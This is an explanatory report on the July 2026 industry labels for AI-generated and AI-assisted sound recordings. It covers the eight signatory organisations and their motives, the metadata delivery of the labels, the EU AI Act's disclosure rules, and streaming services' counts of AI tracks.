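# The eight organisations behind the July 2026 AI music labels, and why they acted

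## The July 2026 announcement and its two labels

On 10 July 2026 eight music organisations announced two voluntary labels for sound recordings on streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music. Both labels concern generative AI, which is software that produces new audio, text or images, often from a written prompt. Suno and Udio, for example, can turn a line of text into a finished song. "AI-Generated" is for recordings whose creative elements come wholly or primarily from generative AI. "AI-Assisted" is for recordings that humans substantially made, with generative AI supplying some expressive elements. The organisations said they acted because fans want to know whether and how AI was used in what they hear.

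The eight organisations made the announcement in a joint press release, IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*. Five of them are trade associations of record companies: IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide; the RIAA (Recording Industry Association of America); A2IM (American Association of Independent Music); WIN (Worldwide Independent Network); and IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies. "Independent" here means any record company other than the three majors, Universal, Sony and Warner. The other three are the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys and signed as "The Grammys"; SAG-AFTRA, an American union of actors, singers and other performers; and the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of more than 180 organisations that campaigns on AI and creative work.

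The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*, which relayed the Journal's report, named only six of the eight organisations, leaving out WIN and IMPALA. Readers of that coverage would think the project was largely American, but independ ​ents' associations in Europe and worldwide had also signed.

The coalition's short announcement contains two definitions totalling about seventy words, a pair of "suggested icons", statements from the signatories, and a promise to work with streaming services, distributors and standards bodies on putting the labels into use.

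### How a recording and its data reach a streaming service

Musicians cannot upload directly to Spotify, Apple Music or Deezer, according to Value The Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*. A record company or distributor delivers the recordings of artists it has under contract. Other musicians use a self-service distributor such as DistroKid.

The audio file comes with metadata such as the title, performers, writers, release date and whether the lyrics are explicit. The standards body DDEX (Digital Data Exchange) maintains the usual format for this metadata, the Electronic Release Notification. In April 2025 DDEX told the World Intellectual Property Organization that it had added a way to mark music as totally, partially or not at all AI-generated. DDEX added the new fields in version 4.3.1, according to its *Electronic Release Notification Message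 Suite*, and they cover individual contributions as well as whole recordings, so one message can credit a human guitarist and an AI singer.

In the distributor LabelGrid's *XML reference*, the AI field for a track comes directly after the field for explicit content and takes one of three values: None, Partly or All. The person uploading chooses from four options on a form, and both "Minor AI assistance only" and "AI generated material portions" become Partly.

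Spotify's AI credits, which it began testing in April 2026, show how an artist's declaration reaches listeners. An artist uploads a track through DistroKid and declares that AI had a part in it. DistroKid adds the declaration to the DDEX metadata, which Spotify reads to display a tag in the song's credits. We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026) points out that no tag appears if the artist declares nothing, because the system does no detection of its own.

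The coalition's labels would rely on the same chain. The release describes icons "supported by metadata and related delivery systems". Artists, record companies and distributors would flag AI use voluntarily, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cited the Journal.

### The two definitions

A recording is AI-Generated if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". The coalition gave three examples:

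- a lead vocal performance generated by AI
- a key instrumental performance generated by AI
- music generated entirely from a prompt

The word "or" joins the examples, so any one of them is enough.

A recording is AI-Assisted if humans substantially created it and it expresses human creativity, but generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". Humans must also have performed "the lead vocal and primary instruments".

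Both labels describe only the sound recording. IFPI and its partners excluded AI use in lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art "at this point". A composition is the song itself (melody and harmony) and a recording is one performance of it, so the labels don't cover a large part of songwriting.

Five invented tracks show how the definitions work. The last column gives the value each track would have under LabelGrid's rules, assuming that the declaration is honest and, for the fifth track, that a human wrote the melody.

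| Track | Coalition's label | Deciding point | LabelGrid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song made only from a prompt | AI-Generated | Entirely prompt-generated | All |
| A human band with an AI lead vocal | AI-Generated | AI lead vocal | Partly |
| A human singer over an AI main instrumental | AI-Generated | AI key instrumental performance | Partly |
| A human singer and band with AI background strings | AI-Assisted | Humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments | Partly |
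| AI-written lyrics, performed entirely by humans | None | Lyrics are outside the system | Partly |

Four of the five tracks have the value Partly, but they cover all three possible outcomes (AI-Generated, AI-Assisted and no label), so a streaming service that read only this field could not choose the right icon. The fields for individual contributions would help because they can mark the singer as AI, but the service would still need to know which singer or instrument counts as the lead.

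The two systems differ even more on a song that AI composed entirely and humans then performed. LabelGrid uses the higher of its recording and composition disclosures, so it would deliver the track marked "All", while the coalition would give it no label. These fields may well change. DDEX says its AI signal currently works at a "very simple level" and that discussions continue.

The exclusions drew immediate criticism. In *AI Labeling*, Marcus Schmahl found it hard to justify leaving lyrics and composition out of a project meant to provide transparency. He also noted that those areas have their own trade organisations, which the announcements did not mention. This is probably the best defence of the narrow scope, because most of the coalition's members represent the people and companies who make recordings, and publishers and songwriters' bodies would expect a say in any label for songs.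 But wider coverage is feasible. Apple Music's tags cover composition, artwork and video as well as the track, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*.

### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

"Primary portion" has no unit of measurement. Suppose a singer and a guitarist record their parts and then use software to produce the drums, bass, keyboards and backing vocals. AI made most of the recording if you count the parts, but humans did if you go by what a listener follows. The examples don't settle the question, because somebody still has to decide whether the AI drums are a "key" performance. The AI-Assisted definition uses a different word, "primary", for the instruments that humans must have played, and the coalition did not say whether the two words mean the same thing. Neither word fits electronic music very well, because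 a producer may program every sound instead of performing it.

Voice conversion is harder to classify. A singer records a full vocal, and software replaces the voice with a different one while keeping the melody and timing. Either label seems fair, because a human performed the lead vocal, as AI-Assisted requires, but AI generated the sound listeners hear, which points to AI-Generated.

The coalition's release summarises the labels as separating "wholly AI recordings" from those where human artists used AI "in limited ways". A human band with an AI singer fits neither description, but the first example puts it under AI-Generated.

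At the lower end, whether a track needs a label depends on what counts as an "expressive element". Mastering, for example, is the final processing that sets a track's loudness and tone. LabelGrid's *AI-Generated Content* tells artists who used an AI mastering service to declare "Minor AI assistance only", which the metadata records as Partly. Under the coalition's wording, the same track might need no label if mastering only polishes what the musicians expressed, or if the software does not count as generative. We Rave You lists other everyday uses, including an AI tool that corrects a singer's pitch and a plug-in that generates a chord progression. The chords would count as composition, and need no label, if a human played them, but they would be part of the recording if the plug-in's own audio stayed in the finished track.

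The word "assisted" can also cause confusion, because the law firm Venable (2026) uses it differently from the coalition. In Venable's proposed taxonomy, assistive tools edit, restore or mix what a person has made, while generative tools create new musical material, from a drum fill to a complete track. An AI drum fill is therefore generative under Venable's taxonomy but most likely AI-Assisted under the coalition's labels. Venable classes AI mixing as assistive, though it may not fall under either coalition label. An artist could honestly give different answers about the same song on forms based on the two vocabularies.

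### The icons and the "explicit" mark

The AI-Generated icon is a black tile with "AI" in white capitals, and the AI-Assisted icon is a white tile with "ai" in lower case. Both use the same letters, so listeners have to learn what the colour and capitalisation mean.

Music Business Worldwide reported that the icons would appear on a track much as the "explicit" mark does today, and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* also compared them to the parental advisory sticker. The RIAA runs that programme too. Its member companies helped create it as a voluntary scheme over four decades ago, and anyone who wants to use the mark must sign a licence, according to the RIAA's *Parental Advisory Label*. The RIAA told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that it introduced a uniform logo in 1990, after parents complained that they could not easily spot the warning.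 Uniform standards for deciding which recordings should carry the logo came later, so there is a precedent for thin definitions in a label's first year.

The current rules, RIAA's *Parental Advisory Logo Standards* (2025), are nine pages long. They also depend on judgement, as record companies should consider context, frequency, emphasis and what the artist's audience expects. But only the record company or artist may determine that a recording is explicit, and participating streaming services must follow that decision and may not add or remove the mark themselves. The standards also state that a missing mark does not prove a recording is free of strong language.

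The AI labels have no such rules yet. If the coalition copied the rule about who decides whether to label a track, a service whose software detected an AI vocal could not label the track against the record company's wishes. That would conflict with Deezer's current practice of tagging tracks based on its own detection. A missing AI label would also be harder to interpret than a missing "explicit" mark. It could mean that humans made the whole recording, that AI wrote a song that humans performed, or that somebody used AI without disclosing it.

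Anyone can check an "explicit" mark by listening to the words, but most listeners in a Deezer and Ipsos study could not tell AI songs from human-made ones. Without detection software, listeners must rely on whoever released the track to label it accurately.

### What the coalition left open

The coalition set no start date, saying only that the labels would be available "in the near future". Three days after the launch, Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) noted that no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt them. The release provides no way to check declarations and no penalty for false ones. It names nobody to settle disputes over which label applies, and it does not mention recordings already on the services.

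Schmahl considers the voluntary design the biggest weakness. This was partly unavoidable, since the RIAA does not represent streaming services and neither it nor its partners can order them to display an icon. But the coalition also did not require record companies to declare AI use, even though its members had more influence over them.

Self-declaration also works best on people who have little to hide. A well-known artist who used AI strings may be happy to say so. Velvet Sundown, a fake band with AI-generated music, images and backstories, passed 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, and an AI-Generated label would have undermined the pretence that the band was real. Smithsonian magazine also describes a cover of "Like a Prayer" with more than 35 million Spotify streams, which musicians and producers in Australia suspected was made with AI. Under the coalition's definitions,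 an AI lead vocal would make the track AI-Generated, but the coalition's release offers no procedure for checking whether the vocal is AI.

About six weeks after the launch, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) adopted the coalition's two definitions to decide which recordings may enter its charts. DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026) reports that ARIA can remove an ineligible track or revoke a number-one award, and that artists can challenge an exclusion with evidence of how they made the recording.

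## The eight organisations and the reasons they gave

The coalition justified the labels by saying that fans want to know about AI in the music they hear. The leaders of the eight organisations also made their own statements, which differ more than the joint announcement suggests. IFPI and the RIAA want to inform listeners, IMPALA wants a system for sorting music by origin, and SAG-AFTRA wants consent and pay for performers. These differences mostly reflect whom each organisation represents.

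Most of the figures below come from IFPI's release. The figure for IMPALA's size comes from its own *Human Artistry Campaign Adds 25+ New Members* (2023), and the figure for WIN is a count of the associations on its *Our Members* page.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Who spoke for it | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPI | More than 8,000 record companies worldwide | Vikki Oakley, chief executive | Fans want to know about AI use |
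| RIAA | Several hundred American record companies | Mitch Glazier, chairman and chief executive | The same (joint statement with IFPI) |
| A2IM | Over 600 independent American record companies | Ian Harrison, chief executive | Trust depends on knowing what is real |
| WIN | 40 associations of independents | Noemí Planas, chief executive | Shared standards for human-centred AI |
| IMPALA | Nearly 6,000 independent music companies in Europe | Helen Smith, executive chair | A provenance system and "quality mark" |
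| Recording Academy | 30,000 songwriters, performers, producers, engineers and other professionals | Harvey Mason jr., chief executive | Artists should be able to tell how they used AI |
| SAG-AFTRA | About 160,000 performers and media workers | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator | Consent and pay must follow transparency |
| Human Artistry Campaign | More than 180 organisations in 34 countries | Moiya McTier, senior adviser | Transparency is one of its principles |

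### IFPI and the RIAA

In a joint statement, Oakley and Glazier said that human artistry and authenticity matter to music lovers worldwide, and that the labels would be easy to understand and use at scale. They acknowledged "the many ways AI is being used creatively" and expected to give fans more detail as the technology develops. They did not mention copyright, consent, royalties or fraud.

That is a narrow statement from two bodies that work mostly on rights and revenue. IFPI describes its mission as promoting the value of recorded music, campaigning for record producers' rights and expanding the commercial uses of recordings. The RIAA's work includes protecting the intellectual property of its members, which include the three major record companies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’*. That article put the RIAA's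 2023 membership at over 1,600 companies, which is hard to reconcile with the "several hundred" in the 2026 release, but the majors' membership is a better indication of the RIAA's influence than either count.

Oakley and Glazier may well be right about what fans want, but the release contains no survey or other evidence about fans. Straight after the joint statement, it gives AI's share of the tracks delivered to Deezer and Apple Music. Those figures measure how much AI music the services receive, and listeners could be indifferent to it however much there is.

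Both organisations had put rights first when they helped to found the Human Artistry Campaign in March 2023. Glazier warned against "rushing heedlessly forward without real thought or respect for law and rights", in the RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023). Three of the campaign's seven principles dealt with copyright: AI developers should license the works they use for training, governments should not create new exemptions for them, and copyright should protect only human creativity. One sentence of another principle dealt with labelling. The 2026 labels cover that point but not the demands around it, since they describe the finished recording and not the music used to train the software.

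### A2IM, WIN and IMPALA

The three independents' associations all spoke of trust, but they want different things from the labels.

A2IM's Harrison said that the bond between artists and fans depends on "people knowing what's real". This goes further than the joint statement from IFPI and the RIAA, because it implies that AI music isn't real. It fits A2IM's earlier position. Richard Burgess, who led A2IM in 2023, said at the campaign's launch that computers could not take over artists' responsibility for shaping culture. He also promised that A2IM would not sit by "while Big Tech once again defines the rules", and a labelling standard written by music organisations is one way to prevent that.

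Planas presented the labels as an application of WIN's *Principles for Generative AI*. WIN published the principles in May 2024, according to Complete Music Update's *WIN publishes key principles for generative AI* (2024). Planas called WIN's approach "human-centered" and "safety-first", where safety means protecting creators and the public from unauthorised deepfakes, stolen identities and misuse of personal data. WIN also asked for clear labels on "any content generated with full or partial AI input", to promote public trust and informed choice.

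Planas was right to call labelling "central" to WIN's approach, but the July labels meet only part of what WIN asked for. WIN's wording has no exception for lyrics, composition or artwork, and a track with AI-written lyrics has partial AI input. WIN also wanted developers to be legally required to keep auditable records of their training data, which a label on a track cannot provide.

IMPALA has the most ambitious plans. Smith welcomed the labels as "an important initial step towards a provenance system", which would record where music comes from and how it was made. Smith wants the industry to embrace it "with pride as a quality mark", and pointed to the Digital Music Plan that IMPALA's board adopted at the end of June, less than two weeks before the announcement.

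In that plan, IMPALA (2026) compares music to food and wine, where producers use origin as a selling point. It proposes categories that would separate:

- artists signed to a record company, whether major or independent
- artists who release their own music
- library material
- AI-generated content, including the tool that produced it

Only the last category is about AI. The others sort human musicians by their business arrangements, so a singer who uploads through DistroKid would be in a different category from one with a record contract, even if both recorded in the same studio with the same band. IMPALA argues that this would help people find diverse music and strengthen "the visibility of independent music". It could do both, but if listeners took the categories as a mark of quality, self-released musicians might lose out to the companies IMPALA represents.

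IMPALA considers any track made with an unlicensed AI tool to be infringing and wants services to block it from upload, payment and recommendations. Under the plan, tracks made with licensed tools would stay available in separate spaces, with labels and filters. They would not appear in recommendations or receive anything from the royalty pool, the money a streaming service divides among the owners of the recordings people played. IMPALA calls AI music "a different product to human music". It doesn't oppose AI as such, and it wants record companies and artists to be free to work with licensed tools.

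The coalition's labels would support only half of this. A service could use them to identify the tracks to keep out of the royalty pool, but not to tell a licensed generator from an unlicensed one, because they don't name the tool. On 30 July 2026, IMPALA described agreement on labels and definitions as "foundational" in the same statement in which it repeated its call to exclude "materially AI generated content" from algorithms and royalty pools.

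IMPALA, one of the eight signatories, had a public plan to use AI labels to withhold royalties, and the joint release linked to it. The plan is IMPALA's rather than the coalition's, because the release proposes no change to payment and none of the other seven leaders mentioned royalty pools. But it makes the label definitions more important. A track with a human singer over an AI main instrumental counts as AI-Generated. If services treated that label as equivalent to IMPALA's "materially AI generated", the singer would earn nothing from the track and would have a strong reason not to declare the AI.

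IMPALA gave one more reason for acting that is not in the release. In its plan, it notes growing calls to regulate streaming, such as through quotas for European content and streaming taxes, and says the industry should take the lead. It hopes that success will "keep regulation to a minimum". Labelling is only one of the plan's five priorities, but it is an obvious area for the industry to act voluntarily before any law requires it.

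### The Recording Academy

Mason was the only leader to present the labels mainly as something for artists to use. Mason said artists and fans need "a clear way to communicate how and when it's being used", and that giving artists "the ability to tell that story" strengthens trust. The Academy's membership helps to explain this. The Recording Academy's *Issues & Policy* describes the Academy as the only membership organisation that represents all music creators "and no corporate members".

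The two icons give little detail about how AI was used. A producer who trained a model on her own old recordings and a producer who asked Suno for a string section would both get "AI-Assisted" if humans performed the lead parts. Mason also said that the initiative keeps authorship "at the center of every song", though the labels exclude composition and lyrics. The Academy's members include songwriters, who don't have to declare AI use in their songwriting under this system.

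Under the labels, artists make the disclosure and AI companies don't have to reveal anything, but the Recording Academy had earlier campaigned for AI companies to give information to artists. In July 2025 it backed the TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill that would give creators access to AI training records so they could find out whether a developer had used their work. Mason also lobbied for the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The Academy also celebrated when Congress left a ten-year ban on state AI laws out of a large domestic policy package, because states such as Tennessee had already acted against deepfakes.

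### SAG-AFTRA

Crabtree-Ireland supported the labels with the most reservations. He called them an important step for listeners. "Transparency is essential, but it is only the beginning," he said, adding that AI should not replace, imitate or exploit artists without consent and fair compensation.

SAG-AFTRA already has AI terms with record companies in the Sound Recordings Code, its collective contract for singers and other recording artists. The *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, an appendix to the code, limits the words "artist" and "singer" to humans and has separate rules for copied voices and invented ones.

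A "Digital Voice Replica" is a clone of one artist's voice, made only from recordings of that voice and recognisable as that artist. Before a company can release a recording that features one, it needs the artist's consent:

- The consent must be in a separate document, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use.
- The artist must normally give it again for each project, though a whole album counts as one project.
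- Artists who have earned at least $7 million in royalties can give blanket consent when they sell professional assets such as publishing rights.
- If the artist has died without giving consent, the company must seek it from whoever holds the artist's rights.

An artist who disputes the consent can ask the company to stop distributing the track. If the company makes a good-faith effort to do so quickly, the artist can't claim anything further. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can award damages up to the company's net revenue from the track.

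A "Synthetic Voice" sounds like a person but not like anyone identifiable, and no singer takes part in a session to make it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) tells members that a company using one in place of singers it would have hired must pay streaming royalties into a fund "as though a human performer had voiced the track". The payment is due only if US copyright law protects the recording, so the company may owe nothing for a song made entirely from a prompt.

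The coalition's labels make none of these distinctions. If an AI voice sings the lead, the track is labelled AI-Generated, whether the voice is invented, cloned with the singer's approval and payment, or cloned without permission. Even a singer who has lost her voice and agrees to a replica would get that label. "Only the beginning" is a fair description from the union's point of view, because the labels don't cover the two things the union's contract regulates.

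The contract is clearer than the coalition about ordinary studio software. It lists products such as Auto-Tune and Melodyne, which correct or alter a singer's pitch, and lets companies keep using such tools in the traditional way. The coalition marks the same boundary only with the phrase "expressive elements".

SAG-AFTRA endorsed the labels less than six months before its current terms expire on 31 December 2026, when the parties have agreed to review and renegotiate the AI provisions. Reliable labels on AI vocals could help the union find recordings for which companies owe money, although Crabtree-Ireland did not give that as a reason.

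### The Human Artistry Campaign

McTier said that transparency is a core principle of the campaign and that the labels deliver on it. That principle dates from the campaign's launch in 2023 and reads, "content generated solely by AI should be labeled describing all inputs and methodology". A two-letter icon doesn't describe inputs or methodology. But the coalition's labels go further than the campaign asked by also covering recordings that humans made with some help from AI.

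The campaign originally gave two purposes for labelling, "informing consumer choices, and protecting creators and rightsholders". McTier's 2026 statement was mainly about consumers. She said that fans "deserve to know" and that honesty is the best policy. She also called the labels "pro-human" and "pro-artist", but did not explain how they would protect anyone. The older text is the better guide to what the members wanted, and in it the campaign treated the interests of listeners and rights holders as compatible.

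### How many independent voices

The other seven signatories had all joined the Human Artistry Campaign by April 2023. A2IM, IFPI, the Recording Academy, the RIAA and SAG-AFTRA were among its first members, and WIN and IMPALA joined within weeks. The campaign has since grown from about 70 members to more than 180, so it also signed on behalf of groups such as photographers and professional athletes, who have little to do with labels on sound recordings. IFPI does not explain in its release how the campaign decides to sign something for its members.

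WIN is a network of associations, including A2IM and IMPALA, and has no record companies as direct members. According to the RIAA, its head, Glazier, also sits on IFPI's board.

Adding up the membership figures in the table would count many companies and people more than once. For example, a record company that belongs to A2IM is represented by three of the eight signatories, since A2IM signed, WIN signed on behalf of A2IM and others, and the campaign signed on behalf of both. A session singer who belongs to SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy is also represented by three.

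The eight organisations are probably better counted as four groups: the recording industry's general associations (IFPI and the RIAA), the independents (A2IM, WIN and IMPALA), the performers' union, and the Academy, whose members are individuals. Even these groups overlap, since some of IFPI's 8,000 companies must be independents.

The four have conflicting interests, which makes their agreement more meaningful than the number of signatures alone. SAG-AFTRA bargains with record companies over pay. Independents compete with majors for playlists and royalties, and IMPALA's plan opposes the minimum number of plays that some services require before they pay for a track, because the withheld money goes to those who already earn the most. Agreeing on the same two definitions took some compromise, or at least definitions loose enough for everyone to sign. But they all earn their living, directly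 or indirectly, from music made by humans. Nobody in the coalition represents people who make music mainly with AI, or listeners, although listeners are the stated beneficiaries.

### Who did not sign

No music publisher or songwriters' society signed in its own name. Several had been members of the Human Artistry Campaign in 2023, including the National Music Publishers' Association, the Songwriters Guild of America, and ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for songwriters and publishers. The American Federation of Musicians, a union that also belonged to the campaign in 2023, did not sign in its own name either, even though its members include instrumentalists and one of the coalition's tests is whether AI generated a "key instrumental performance". The campaign's signature may cover all these groups indirectly.

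No streaming service, distributor or AI developer was among the eight either. The coalition's promise to cooperate on implementation did not include developers such as Suno. The coalition did not explain any of these absences.

At least one publishers' group outside the coalition drew nearly the same distinction as the coalition did. IMPF represents independent music publishers, who by its own figures had 26.3% of the global publishing market in 2024 and revenues of €2.7 billion. On 3 June 2026, five weeks before the labels, IMPF (2026) answered a European Commission consultation on AI disclosure, asking the Commission to treat content that is "wholly or primarily AI-generated" differently from content where AI was a limited assistive tool.

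IMPF was more open about its commercial reasons. It said that consumers prefer human work, but also that advertisers and film-makers who license music could pay for a synthetic track without realising that it "carries no copyright value". IMPF argued that such a track is like public-domain material because nobody can grant an exclusive licence to it. In its view, unlabelled AI music therefore displaces songs that publishers could have licensed. This argument applies only to music without enough human authorship to qualify for copyright, so it is weaker for AI-assisted work. IMPF also wanted disclosure to help rights holders find out whether an AI output had copied their songs.

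Its list of cases to cover included AI translations of lyrics, AI "covers" and synthetic vocals over existing compositions. The coalition's labels would apply to the synthetic vocals, but not to an AI-translated lyric that a human sings.

### What European law requires

The coalition's one stated practical reason besides transparency was that the labels support "compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions". It didn't name a law, but the obvious candidate is Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the announcement.

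Article 50 gives different duties to the companies that make AI systems and to the people who use them. A company that offers a song generator under its own name is a "provider" and must put a machine-readable mark in the audio so that software can detect it as AI-generated. This also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a delay the EU added late in the process, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* recounts.

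Listeners can't see or hear a machine-readable mark, so this duty doesn't produce a label. It could still help with the coalition's biggest practical problem, dishonest declarations. A distributor could check an uploaded file for the mark and compare the result with the artist's declaration. That would work only if the mark survived editing and conversion, and the Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve such marks.

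Anyone who uses AI professionally is a "deployer", including individuals who regularly earn money from what they make. Personal use is excluded, so a teenager who generates a birthday song for a friend has no duties under Article 50, whereas somebody who uploads AI albums every week for the royalties does. When a record company has its staff make an AI vocal, the deployer is the company, not the staff.

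Deployers must disclose AI audio only if it is a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An AI imitation of a famous singer easily meets this definition. In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) gives AI music that resembles "the individual style of existing artists" as an example, so a song can qualify without a cloned voice. The resemblance must be strong, however, or almost every generated pop song would count.

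An original AI song is harder to classify as a deep fake, because the Act refers to "existing" persons and an invented singer does not exist. But the Commission reads the word broadly, to include anyone who "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". It also counts realistic AI-generated personas as persons, and voice and performances as characteristics that a deep fake can imitate. On that reading, an original song by a fake band such as Velvet Sundown would probably be a deep fake if the audience took the band for real people.

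The Commission argues that the law aims to prevent deception, and that a convincing invented person can deceive people as well as a copied one can. The plain meaning of "existing" counts against this reading, because the word seems to have no function if it covers people who never lived. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could choose the narrower reading, but anyone releasing AI music in Europe would be rash to rely on that for now.

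The table applies the Commission's guidelines to five invented cases, each released professionally in the EU. Only the first closely follows one of the Commission's examples.

| Release | Coalition's label | Must the deployer disclose a deep fake? |
|---|---|---|
| A song with an AI vocal in the style of a famous singer | AI-Generated | Yes, if the resemblance is strong |
| An original AI song by an invented, realistic singer | AI-Generated | Probably, if listeners would think the singer is real |
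| An AI instrumental with no performer's name or picture | AI-Generated | Unclear |
| A human singer and band with AI background strings | AI-Assisted | Probably not |
| A human recording with a realistic AI video of a concert that never happened | None | Probably, for the video |

The last row is awkward for the coalition because deep fakes are often pictures and videos, which the labels don't cover. A photograph of a fake band could need disclosure under Article 50, but no coalition label would apply to it. Conversely, background strings made with AI get a label that the law probably doesn't require.

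Where the two do overlap, an icon could be useful. Deployers can't rely on the hidden mark in the file, because the disclosure must be clear to people at their first exposure, without special tools or extra steps. For evidently artistic works, including music, the Commission allows lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil enjoyment of the work, so deployers don't have to interrupt a song with a spoken warning. An icon next to the title would probably be enough on a phone. A tag inside the song credits is harder to defend, since a listener has to open the credits to see it. Neither helps someone listening through a speaker without a screen.

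The artist or record company also needs the streaming service to show the icon. The Commission says that deployers can rely on the labelling tools of very large online platforms if those tools give a clear disclosure, and the same should apply to other services. But the coalition set no start date for its labels, while the legal duty had a fixed start date. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a deployer whose track is a deep fake can't defend itself by saying that the industry's scheme is voluntary.

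Disclosure doesn't make a deep fake lawful either. The Commission states that copyright, data protection and rights over a person's voice still apply to labelled content. If someone cloned a singer's voice without permission, the singer could still sue even if the track carried the correct AI-Generated icon. The Australian association ARIA drew the same distinction when it welcomed the labels on 10 July, saying that labelling gives fans transparency but creators depend on copyright for consent and payment.

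## Counts of AI tracks on streaming services

The figures for the share of AI music in the coalition's July release came from Deezer and Apple Music, which both have their own detection software. TIDAL, another streaming service, published a similar figure in November 2026. Roughly a third to a half of new tracks on these services are now entirely AI-generated, but people play very few of them.

### Deezer's series

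The French streaming service Deezer has published counts of "fully AI-generated" tracks since January 2025. The first two rows of the table come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming service Deezer says more than 18% of new content is* (2025), and the rest come from Deezer's press releases. The last column is calculated by subtracting the AI tracks from the total uploads implied by the other two figures.

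| Published | AI tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks per day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | Over 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 (for June) | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |
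| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of other tracks has hardly changed, so nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI. There is no sign in these figures that musicians have stopped releasing their own recordings. But the calculation is rough. The dip in September 2025 probably comes from rounding, since Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) gave the count only as "over 30,000". A month earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 tracks a day but a share of only about 20%.

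When the coalition announced its labels on 10 July 2026, Deezer's latest published figure for AI's share of new uploads was 44%, from April. Eleven days later, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gave an average of 90,000 AI tracks a day for June. The 50% in the title applied only to peak days, but The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported it as the share for the whole month. If other uploads stayed at about 95,000 a day, AI's average share in June was about 49%, close to the reported figure.

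The newest count, in Deezer's 13 October release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), repeats both June numbers. Uploads may have levelled off over the summer, or Deezer may have reused its July wording, which is almost identical.

Deezer's running totals are harder to reconcile with its daily counts. Deezer (2026) reported detecting 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and its October release gave a total of 42 million for January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day, well above the highest daily average Deezer has published. A scan of tracks already in the catalogue could explain the difference.

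### Apple Music and TIDAL

Oliver Schusser, a vice-president at Apple Music, told Billboard in April 2026 that more than a third of monthly uploads were 100% AI-generated. *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs With "Made With AI" Tag* (Schmahl, 2026) relayed the interview and added that Apple has an in-house detector. *Apple Music’s Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) still used the same figure in late August.

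Deezer's share that April was ten points higher, at 44%. "More than a third" could mean 40%, so the real gap may be smaller. The two detectors may also use different criteria for what counts as AI, and distributors don't have to send every track to every service.

TIDAL's figures are more recent and more detailed. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks TIDAL received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, with a peak above 60% on 6 November. TIDAL is banning such tracks from 9 December and expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day. This is close to Deezer's 90,000 and a useful check on it, because TIDAL's detector comes from a different company, Ircam Amplify.

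About 27 million tracks in TIDAL's catalogue are fully AI-generated, a number Resnikoff (2026) also reported in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*. Such tracks make up a smaller share of the catalogue (6.3%) than of recent deliveries (43%) because the catalogue includes decades of older recordings. TIDAL traced 94% of the AI-generated tracks in its catalogue to one generator, Suno.

Deezer, Apple and TIDAL are mostly counting the same songs, because distributors typically send a song to many services at once. Adding their counts together would therefore count many songs more than once.

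### Uploads, listening and fake listening

News reports often confuse three percentages:

- **Share of uploads:** how many newly delivered tracks are AI-generated.
- **Share of listening:** how much of all listening goes to AI tracks.
- **Fake share of AI listening:** how many plays of AI tracks come from stream manipulation, meaning fake listening, usually by bots, to collect royalties or raise chart positions.

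The table gives the newest figure for each.

| Service | Share of uploads | Share of listening | Fake share of AI listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Over 50% on peak days (October 2026) | 1–3% of streams (October 2026) | Up to 85% (2025) |
| Apple Music | More than a third (April 2026) | Under 0.5% of listening time (April 2026) | – |
| TIDAL | 43% (90 days to November 2026) | – | – |

TIDAL reported that 96% of its 27 million AI tracks had no plays in three months. People or bots played the other tracks, about a million, at least once. Houghton's commentary described the tracks as noise "that 96% of listeners ignore", but the figure is a share of tracks, not listeners. A few popular AI songs could reach most of a service's listeners while millions of others had no plays.

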